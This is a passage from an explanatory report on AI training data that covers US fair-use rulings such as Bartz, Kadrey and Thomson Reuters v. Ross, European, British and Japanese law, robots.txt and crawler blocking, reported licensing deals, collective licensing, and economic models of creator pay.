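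Sales have since resumed. An auction in June 2026 raised $3.5 billion (Telecompaper, *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*). The next large one is scheduled to begin on 27 April 2027 (Telecompaper, *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). The winners will have to help pay for moving the satellite companies that now use the band (Brome, 2026, *FCC Announces Upper C-Band Spectrum Auction*), so existing users will again receive compensation.

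Becker's argument helps explain why Congress stopped giving phone licences away and why it restored auctions after letting them lapse. It would not have helped anyone in 1959 predict whether the first auction would come in five years or in fifty.

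## What courts and governments have decided about training data

In the United States, judges rather than Congress have so far decided who may copy books and articles to train AI. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, and the dispute is over how far fair use limits that right when a developer copies the work to train a model. Two district judges in California have let developers train on books without permission, one of them only because the authors brought too little evidence. An appeals court in Philadelphia has held that a company may not train a competing product on a rival's editorial work. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies, and the outcome of most of them depends on fair use.

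The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

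The statute gives no formula for combining the four fair use factors. Courts have decided the AI cases on the first, the purpose and character of the use, and the fourth, the effect on the market for the work. A developer that loses on fair use owes damages, and the court can also order it to stop, which gives the copyright owner the protection of a property rule.

### Two rulings on books

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a library of books by downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites and later buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Three authors sued. On 23 June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately.

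Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. They feared that it would flood the market with competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing writers. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and kept one digital copy in its place. Downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and buying the same titles later did not excuse it.

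Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites to train its Llama models. They argued that Llama could repeat parts of their books, but testers could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, but Chhabria dismissed this argument as circular.

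Chhabria thought a third argument, now known as market dilution, could have won. A model trained on novels can write endless new ones, which may take sales from human authors even if they copy no one's sentences. The plaintiffs had barely raised this argument and offered no meaningful evidence of lost sales, so Meta won. Chhabria added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors.

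The judges disagree about which competition counts. Alsup's analogy works for a single pupil, who takes years to learn and then writes a few books. A model can produce thousands of books in a day, so the effect on authors' incomes could be far larger. But copyright has never protected authors from competitors who merely learned from their work. Courts could use sales figures to measure the effect, but not to decide whether the law should count it.

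### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. In July 2025 he let the three authors represent everyone whose books met certain conditions, including registration with the US Copyright Office. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

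The settlement covered about 482,460 works, so the price of each was

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109

before lawyers' fees, with author and publisher often sharing what remained. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone has wilfully infringed. Across the whole class, that would have come to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic paid about 2 per cent of the maximum, but a company facing even a small chance of a $72 billion judgment had good reason to settle.

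Anthropic paid $3,109 per book for having taken pirated copies, so the figure is not the price of training on a book. The settlement gave it no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book and scanned it. At $20 a copy, that would have cost less than $10 million for all the works in the class. The right that Alsup recognised is therefore worth roughly the price of one copy to the copyright owner, unless the developer pirates the book.

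The class action also solved a transaction-cost problem. Few authors could have afforded to sue over $3,000, and Anthropic could not have negotiated with each of them. But owners of unregistered works got nothing, and many of the books Anthropic had downloaded were unregistered. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training, and other judges can disagree with it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

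The first appellate ruling on AI training concerns a search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of an opinion's points of law, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross, a startup, used Westlaw's headnotes. Ross wanted a program that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they graded as great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question.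 The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions, but it showed users only text from court opinions, which nobody owns.

Ross advertised its service as a similarly priced alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

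The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use for a jury to decide, but changed his mind in February 2025. He examined 2,830 headnotes and found that for 2,243 of them, the memo question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the judicial opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He ruled that this copying was not fair use, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026.

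The court first had to decide whether copyright could protect the headnotes. Ross argued that they were too close to the opinions they summarise. The judges found them creative enough because an editor must choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to word them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which says that when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them. Otherwise, the first person to write the idea down would own it. The objection has some force for a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, but would have much less for a novel.

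On the first fair-use factor, the court considered the purpose of the finished product. Ross argued that training a program differed from publishing headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges accepted this was "arguably" a slight difference but called the use "minimally transformative at best" because it served a competing research service. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross had conceded at oral argument in June that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user. Ross relied on an April 2026 ruling in which the same court found that a website could probably republish private building standards that had become law. But that website was telling people what the law required, and its opponent had not shown any lost sales.

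The rulings in *Ross* and *Bartz* are consistent. Ross built its product to replace Westlaw, whereas Claude is not a substitute for any particular book that Anthropic copied. The *Ross* court also stressed that Ross's program was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This difference helps authors, because copyright protects creative works more strongly.

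The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large suits over generative AI are in California and New York, where judges may follow it but do not have to.

### If a lost licence fee counts as harm

The part of *Ross* that could have the widest effect is its analysis of the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the copied work. Suppose a developer copies a newspaper's archive for training, and the newspaper loses no readers. The developer would have paid 60 for a licence if it had needed one. If the law requires permission, the newspaper has lost 60, and the copying is less likely to be fair. If the law does not require permission, nobody would have paid, so the newspaper has lost nothing and the copying is more likely to be fair. The reasoning is circular, because it decides whether permission is required by looking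 at a licensing market that exists only if permission is required.

American courts faced this problem long before AI. In 1994 an appeals court in New York ruled on a case in which scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles. By then, publishers had set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences. The court counted the lost licence fees as harm to the publishers, but said judges should consider only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This limit stops owners from claiming a lost fee for every use. It also means publishers can strengthen their legal position by organising a market before they sue.

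Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. Bibas had counted them, calling a market for data to train legal AI "obvious" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Because fair use is a defence, Ross had to show that no such market was likely to develop, and Bibas found that Ross had not shown this. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn't Say About Fair Use* calls the question of a potential training market enormously complicated for generative AI, and notes that several firms were already rushing to sell licences.

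On appeal, Ross argued that it would be circular to find harm in a training market that Thomson Reuters had created. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters claimed three harms: Ross competed with Westlaw, spoiled Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of its headnotes for its own AI, and damaged a potential market for licences. The appeals court accepted that a licensing market was relevant. In a passage that Mills quotes, it found that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on the headnotes, and the lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that there was no market.

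This answer is not fully convincing. Thomson Reuters's own use of its headnotes shows that they are valuable as training data, but not that it would have sold them to Ross. It had refused Ross a licence because the two were competitors. The best-supported harm is the loss of Westlaw customers. Counting that harm is not circular, and the result would probably have been the same without the licensing market. Mills's headline, that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists, is therefore too broad.

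The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), which supported Ross, argued that only harm to a market for protected expression should count. Copyright covers an author's wording but not the facts or ideas in it. If a developer pays mainly to learn which passages answer which questions, on this view most of the fee is for something the author never owned. Fifteen law professors took the opposite side in Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, and denied that the analysis is circular. One reason to agree with them is that every market in rights depends on the law. A novelist can sell film rights only because the statute grants them, and nobody thinks it circular to count a lost film deal. But everyone accepts that making a film of a novel requires permission, while it is still disputed whether training does.

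Existing licences cannot settle the matter either, because some of them are payments to avoid a lawsuit. Let *p* be the chance that a court rules against a developer, and *L* what the developer would then owe for each book. It will pay up to

*p* × *L*

for a licence, even if it believes that training is lawful. With *p* at 30 per cent and *L* at $3,000, that is $900. If a ruling like *Ross* raises *p* to 60 per cent, the figure becomes $1,800. More owners will then offer licences and more developers will buy them, and the next judge will see a livelier market. A ruling the other way would shrink the market and make the next such ruling easier. This resembles the cascade in Baker and Conning's model of enclosure, where each person fences if others are expected to.

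A judge could avoid this circular reasoning by looking for harm that would exist even if no one sold licences, such as lost sales of the original. A better test for society is whether the right encourages new work. Protecting headnotes passes this test, because Thomson Reuters would have less reason to pay editors to write them if rivals could use them to take its customers.

### The Justice Department takes the developers' side

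In September 2026 the US Justice Department argued in a court filing that training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to this argument, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross later that month.

Judges do not have to follow the department's reading of the Copyright Act, so the filing matters only as far as its arguments persuade them. The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, read the Act differently in May 2025, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought unlicensed copying was harder to defend where developers could readily buy licences, and it took market dilution seriously. The government also objects when foreign companies train on the outputs of American models, which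 is in some tension with a broad right to learn from other people's work.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

Legislatures elsewhere have written rules for computer analysis of text, though most did so before today's chatbots existed. A European Union directive of 2019 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis). Owners can opt out, but for material on the open web they must do so in machine-readable form. Research organisations may copy for scientific research even if the owner objects.

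The opt-out works like the fence-out rule on the Great Plains, since owners who put up no barrier have no claim. A notice is much cheaper than a fence, but it helps only if crawlers obey it, and only against later copying. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Its drafters meant this to apply wherever the training took place, so that developers could not avoid it by training abroad.

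A German case tested what counts as an opt-out. LAION, a non-profit, had downloaded a photograph while building a large index of captioned images that developers use to train image generators. The photo agency's website banned automated copying, but only in ordinary English. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg upheld LAION's victory, partly because machines could not reliably act on such a notice in 2021, when the copying took place. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Current models read English easily, so the same notice might be valid today, which would make it easier for rights holders to opt out.

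In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the exception for data mining did not cover them. The ruling was open to appeal.

A week earlier, a London judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an illegal copy which Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store any of Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty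 permission to appeal on this point.

The rulings differ partly because ChatGPT could recite the songs, whereas nobody showed that Stable Diffusion stored the photographs. If courts settle on the view that weights can contain a copy, an author could sue in any country where a company offers the model, even if the company trained it somewhere more permissive. Otherwise, developers can train models wherever the law suits them and sell them everywhere else.

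British law allows computer analysis of copyrighted works without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed allowing commercial training too unless rights holders opted out, as in the EU. Musicians and writers campaigned against the proposal. In March 2026 the government said it was no longer the preferred option, and left the existing law in place.

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has let anyone copy works for data analysis, including commercial training, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. Owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner, and official guidance gives the example of a database that its owner sells for analysis. So even in Japan an owner can gain a right by creating a market, but only by offering something for sale.

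| Place | Commercial training without permission | What an owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use; two district rulings for developers, one appellate ruling against a direct competitor | Sue over pirated copies, competing products or lost sales |
| European Union | Allowed with lawful access | Opt out in machine-readable form |
| United Kingdom | No exception, but the law reaches only copying in the UK | Refuse, or sell a licence |
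| Japan | Generally allowed | Sell a database for analysis, or show unreasonable harm |

### Which way the law is moving

Since early 2025, owners have gained more than they have lost, mostly through claims about how developers obtained their data and what they built with it. The developer in *Bartz* paid heavily for pirating books, the court in *Ross* protected a company whose material had been used to build a direct competitor, and the Munich court held a developer liable because its model could reproduce text it was trained on. None of these cases gives an owner a general right to stop a developer from buying a book and training on it.

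Lawyers disagree about how widely courts will apply *Ross*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the rights holders' view in its title. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. Rights holders are also trying claims that may not depend on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it bypassed technical barriers on their websites and copied articles.

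The first federal appeals court to rule on a generative model will probably hold that training on lawfully acquired text is fair use if the model neither repeats the text nor replaces its source. The odds are perhaps two in three. They would fall if an appeals court in California or New York accepted lost training fees as harm in a generative case, because licences are now common enough for most large publishers to point to a market. They would also fall with good evidence of market dilution, such as a drop in sales of the kinds of books that models write most easily, compared with the kinds they write badly.

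The Supreme Court or Congress could overturn any of these rulings. Congress could also let developers copy works for a fixed fee, which would end both free copying and the owner's right to refuse. In Europe, the next large change may come from the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 a Hungarian court hearing a publisher's case against Google asked it whether training a chatbot counts as copying and whether the exception for data mining covers it. The Court's answers bind judges in all 27 member states.

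## How access to training data is fenced, licensed and priced

Although the courts have not yet settled who may copy web pages, many website owners already try to keep AI crawlers out, and the largest publishers sell access. Even an owner with no copyright claim can refuse to send a page. The developer must then pay for it, get round the barrier or do without. Owners do this partly because they are losing readers. Fagan (2026) links the spread of paywalls and restrictions to AI-generated summaries, which answer a question without sending the reader to the source site.

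### Robots.txt

Most websites publish their rules for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. A compliant crawler requests this file before anything else on the site. It looks for the section under its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler, or under an asterisk, which covers every crawler. A line reading "Disallow: /archive/" means the crawler should skip every page in that folder.

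The website's server will send a page from the archive folder to any program that requests it, so the file restrains only companies that choose to comply. An owner who wants to exclude AI developers but keep search engines must also know the name of every AI crawler, and a crawler can give a false name.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web-scraping tools, found a valid robots.txt file on 75.8 per cent of 11,100 popular sites. According to Zyte, 12.7 per cent of sites tell AI crawlers by name to stay out of at least some pages, and another 27.2 per cent turn away all bots. Only 1.8 per cent expressly allow AI crawlers.

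Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tested whether bots obey robots.txt (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They posted three versions of the file on a busy site for two weeks each, making each version stricter than the last. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely read the file at all. Some of the apparent violators were probably impostors using a well-known crawler's name. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite tested seven AI bots and found that six obeyed the file, as their operators had promised. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

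Other figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for monitoring and charging bots and so benefits if the problem looks serious. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13.26 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. TollBit also studied page fetchers, which load a single page when a chatbot's user asks a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of those in Europe reached pages that sites had closed to them, according to PPC Land (2026).

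Page fetchers are a poor guide to how training crawlers behave. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its page fetcher, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect the file. TollBit counts every visit to a page that robots.txt closes to bots as a violation, whatever the operator has promised. Training crawlers still produce 67.5 per cent of AI traffic, according to a security firm's report cited by Fortune (2026), but their share is shrinking.

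### Barriers that a server enforces

A login wall is stronger, because the server sends the page only to visitors with an account. The site can close an account that requests thousands of pages an hour. Visitors also accept terms of service when they sign up, so a developer that scrapes the site may be sued for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement. But search engines and casual readers cannot see the page either.

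Sites can also set puzzles meant to be hard for machines, or block troublesome internet addresses. Kim and colleagues note that AI now solves the puzzles easily and that bots can switch addresses.

A newer method is to block crawlers before they reach the site. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of web domains, receives each request first and can refuse it. In July 2026 it divided AI bots into those that index pages for search, those that act for a user, and those that collect training data. Since 15 September, for domains new to its network, it has blocked the last two kinds by default on pages with advertisements. If a customer blocks training, Cloudflare also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, and it puts Google's main crawler in this group.

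Like barbed wire, Cloudflare's crawler controls make exclusion much easier. The owner of a small site no longer has to learn the names of crawlers or watch server logs. Ranchers chose where to put the wire, but many site owners will keep whatever setting Cloudflare chose for them.

A site can also charge crawlers instead of refusing them. Under pay-per-crawl, the server returns a price, and the crawler either pays for the page or leaves. TollBit reports that bots hit its paywall about 360 per cent more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, although hits do not measure payments. Cloudflare has since moved from charging for each crawl to paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. A single crawl may contribute to a million answers or to none, so it is hard to set a sensible price in advance.

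Really Simple Licensing is a standard, machine-readable format in which publishers can state what a developer may do with a page and at what price. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* explains that the scheme includes a collective that negotiates and collects royalties for publishers. The scheme makes it easier to find out a publisher's terms, but developers have little reason to pay if they can still get the page for free.

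Besides the cost of the technology, blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's revenue. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If advertising revenue falls in proportion to traffic, a publisher that earns $1 million a year from advertising would lose $70,000. A large newspaper may recover that through a licence, but a small site that no developer will approach may be better off allowing the crawlers.

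Blocking also works best against crawlers that identify themselves. Digiday reports that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors. Stricter barriers may therefore hinder researchers, archivists and companies that are open about their crawling more than companies that disguise their bots.

### What developers buy

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 content deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals and found that 57 disclosed no price. The other 16 were worth at least $677.3 million in total. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals. Only six of the 73 shared revenue with the people who had created the material.

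Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected the reported prices below.

| Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Newspaper archives and current articles | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
| Reddit, Google | A continuing feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times, Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20–25 million a year |
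| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Freepik, unnamed AI companies | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents an image |
| Independent video makers, OpenAI and others | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute |
| Mercor, several AI developers | New work that experts produce to order | About $450 million a year in revenue for Mercor |

Archives are harder to keep selling than feeds of new material or commissioned work. A developer that has trained on an archive may see little reason to renew, and may already have much of the material in datasets it downloaded years ago. A feed of new posts or articles gives the seller more power, because the seller can cut it off at any time. Commissioned work is even easier to control, because nobody else has a copy when the developer receives it. Mercor, for example, finds doctors, lawyers and other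 specialists to write problems, answers and assessments, and the price covers their time.

HarperCollins's price of $5,000 is far above the $20 or so it costs to buy and scan a book under the *Bartz* ruling, but Microsoft was also paying for legal certainty. The contract limits how much of a book Microsoft's model may reproduce. Some licences also settle disputes. Warner Music, for example, ended its lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio by licensing its catalogue to them.

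### When a deal costs more than the work is worth

Most individual works add very little to a large model. If each work adds *v* to the model's value, an owner has *n* works, and a licence costs *t* to negotiate, the two sides can gain from a deal only if

*n* × *v* > *t*

Suppose each work is worth $1 to a developer, and a licence costs the developer $50 to negotiate, however many works it covers. A blogger with one essay will not get a deal at any price, because the negotiation alone would cost more than the essay is worth. A licence is worth negotiating only if the owner has more than 50 works. A licence for a publisher's million articles would create a surplus of $999,950 for the two sides to bargain over.

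This explains why the sellers in the table are mostly publishers, platforms and agencies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) also observes that sophisticated commercial owners are easier to find and negotiate with than individual non-professionals. The law professor Matthew Sag writes in ProMarket that licensing "does not scale."

For the open web, a rough calculation supports Sag. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite an estimate of about 15 trillion tokens of public internet text. At 130,000 tokens per book, that is equivalent to about 115 million books. Licensing it all at HarperCollins's price would cost about $577 billion, before any negotiation. Either the price must be far lower for ordinary text, or developers will license only a small part of what they use.

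Publishers reply that developers mainly need professional writing, and that relatively few companies own most of it. This is a fair answer for news and books, but it doesn't help forum users or amateur photographers. Licensing may also favour rich developers. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that only a few large AI companies are likely to be able to afford the best archives.

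Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate licences for creators and users, which could lower the cost of each deal. If negotiating a licence cost ten cents, an essay worth $1 would become worth licensing. The agents would still need information about the essay's owner and value, and Jurcys and Fenwick acknowledge that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate.

### The anticommons

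In an anticommons, the opposite of open access, so many owners can each block the use of a resource that people use it too little. The law professor Michael Heller popularised the idea in 1998 with the example of Moscow shops that stood empty while traders sold from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations had a say over each shop, and any of them could prevent a lease.

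Suppose a developer wants to train on a film, and the owners do not know what it is worth to the developer, except that any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A single owner does best by asking for 50. The developer accepts half the time, so the owner earns 25 on average. If *n* owners must all agree and each sets a price separately, each will ask for

100 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With nine owners, each asks for 10, so the total price is 90 and the developer accepts only one time in ten. The owners together then earn 9 on average, much less than a single owner would. Each owner ignores that raising its own price makes the deal less likely and so reduces what the other eight can expect to earn.

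The idea of an anticommons applies less widely to training data than it may appear. A developer can leave out one blogger, or a thousand, and train on similar text from others, so no single blogger can hold up the model. The obstacle is the cost of dealing with so many people. A true anticommons arises where one work has several owners. For instance, an author and a publisher may both claim the right to license a book for training because neither had thought of that use when they signed their contract. HarperCollins dealt with this by offering authors half the fee.

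### Whether collective licensing can work

In music, a radio station pays a collecting society for a blanket licence, and the society divides the money among songwriters. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), published by a licensing body, argues that such organisations are uniquely placed to do the same for AI.

Collective licensing saves on negotiation, but a collecting society still has to find and pay every author. Suppose a million authors have each written one work that adds $1 to a model's value. Separate deals at $50 each would cost $50 million to create $1 million of value. If a society instead spent $100,000 negotiating a single licence and 30 cents registering and paying each author, the total would be $400,000, leaving $600,000 to share. At $2 per author, the total would be $2.1 million, and the scheme would lose money.

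In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, examined whether collective licensing of training data is feasible. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the article as finding that large publishers may succeed in licensing training data, but individual authors face costs that make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention. Samuelson's slides for a November 2025 talk, *Generative AI*, set out the practical problems. Ownership records for material on the internet are incomplete, and only music has a developed system of collecting societies. Owners who agree prices together may need an exemption from antitrust law, and nobody knows how much each work contributes to a model. Samuelson concludes that "transaction costs would likely swamp payouts."

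The proposed settlement of a lawsuit over Google's scanning of books is a discouraging precedent. Authors and publishers agreed that Google would pay $60 a book and could then sell access to the collection, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to a registry for rights holders, but a court refused to approve the deal. Samuelson also warns that compulsory licences could keep out new developers, which established developers might welcome.

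Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has been developing a collective licence for AI. Publishers who join through one of its partner societies pay nothing up front and can still make their own deals, and the society keeps a little over 5 per cent of what it collects, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. The fee can probably stay this low because the members are publishers with substantial catalogues. The scheme does not show that a society could pay millions of bloggers as cheaply.

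Governments can help by letting a collecting society license the works of non-members who don't object. European law already lets developers copy works for data mining unless the owner opts out. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that a national scheme could therefore cover only works whose owners had opted out, and that an owner who wanted no licence at all would have to opt out of both data mining and the collective licence. A Spanish proposal required developers to stop using a withdrawn work within ten working days but did not specify how to remove it from a model already trained on it.

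A statutory licence would instead apply a liability rule, under which developers would have to pay owners but would not need their consent. *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, found this the best policy under most of the assumptions it tested. A statutory licence would still need a way to get the payments to the right people.

### Three models of who should own data and who gets paid

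Jones and Tonetti argue that consumers should own their data because they would sell it more widely than firms would. This argument depends on firms being able to learn from one another's data. Suppose a carmaker's driving records are worth 2 to each of nine competitors, but selling to them would cost the carmaker 25 in lost business. It can collect at most 18, so it keeps the records to itself, even though sharing them would give car buyers better and cheaper cars. Drivers who owned the records would lose no business. If they put the loss of privacy at 5, they could sell to all nine competitors and gain up to 13.

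The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, objects that data is often less useful to a company that did not collect it. Researchers at New York University asked engineers and executives how they might use data exported from Facebook to compete with it. They concluded that the data was not enough to copy Facebook and too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. When the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report cast doubt on whether another company could easily absorb it.

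This objection is weaker for text, since any developer can train on the same novel. But novels take effort to write and are not a by-product of consumption, so an economic model of creative work has to include that effort.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models creators who choose how much to invest in quality. If AI companies can take the work without paying, creators have too little reason to make it good. More surprisingly, they find that strong individual rights also fail, even when negotiation is free. They assume that a dominant AI company sets the price and creators respond.

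A simplified example shows why. Let each unit of quality be worth 10 to society, and let quality *q* cost the creator *q*²/2. The best choice is *q* = 10, which yields 100 at a cost of 50. If the company pays *w* per unit, the creator chooses *q* = *w*, and the company's profit is

(10 − *w*) × *w*

The company does best by paying 5. Quality is then only 5, and the net benefit to society falls from 50 to 37.5. The creator owns the work outright and sells it willingly, but the company holds down the price because it is the only buyer.

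Dai and colleagues find that the shortfall is greatest for the most original creators, because the company prefers representative data. They also model what happens over time. As AI improves, people rely on it more, and their work becomes more alike. Developers then train on this work, and the AI gets worse. Other researchers had found that AI models can deteriorate when they train on their own output, but here the decline happens even if the company keeps buying new work from people.

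Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each one according to how much their work contributes. This restores the best outcome in their model, but only because they assume the intermediary knows everyone's contribution and acts faithfully for its members. Samuelson's objection that nobody can measure these contributions applies fully here. They also assume a single buyer, which is too pessimistic while several developers compete for data, although OpenAI's share of the known deals suggests that buyers have some market power.

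Paying creators for training data can also change what they do for a living. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' pictures alongside an AI generator trained on them. There are two creators, and one's work is better than the other's. Buyers have different tastes, and the generator can match each taste exactly. Staying on the platform costs creators something, and if they leave, they take their training data with them.

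Suppose the weaker of two creators needs 10 to cover the cost of staying on the platform and receives half the revenue from her own pictures. If the platform pays nothing for training data, she will leave unless her sales reach at least 20, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough to attract buyers. Now suppose the platform must also give creators half of its AI revenue of 60, split equally between the two. The weaker creator then receives 15 even if she sells nothing. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales to keep her, so it raises the price of human work, and her customers switch to the AI.

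In this model, compensation makes all the creators better off, including the one who loses all her customers. The platform and its customers are worse off, though total benefits rise. "Displacement" here means a change in the source of a creator's income. The effect disappears if using the generator takes enough effort. It also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, but withdrawal gives them little power over a developer that has already copied their work and sells its model elsewhere.

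In both of the 2026 models, a right to be paid can leave important problems unsolved, because the outcome also depends on the number of buyers and whether a creator can credibly threaten to leave. Nobody has yet tested either model against what creators did after a licensing deal.

### Synthetic data and the price ceiling

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which models generate, and this limits what they will pay for human work. Suppose an archive would add 100 to a model's value, while a synthetic substitute would add 70 and cost 20 in computing, for a net gain of 50. The developer will pay at most 50 for the archive, because at any higher price it would gain more from the substitute. If the computing cost falls to 10, the most it will pay drops to 40.

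Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that free public collections also hold down commercial prices, including Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the Protein Data Bank. They add that synthetic data cannot fully replace varied, real-world data on unusual cases and new fields. For example, a model cannot generate yesterday's election result if it was never given that result, or reliably correct its own medical errors if it cannot detect them.

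The price ceiling is therefore low for ordinary prose and stock images, and much higher for current news and specialist work, whose sellers can also most easily exclude buyers who do not pay. There is perhaps a three in four chance that by the end of 2028, most publicly reported spending on training data will go to continuing feeds and newly commissioned work rather than archives. That chance would fall if an American appeals court held that developers need a licence to train general-purpose models on published text, since developers would then have to pay for even material with many substitutes or leave it out.

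## How model weights are protected, and how they leak

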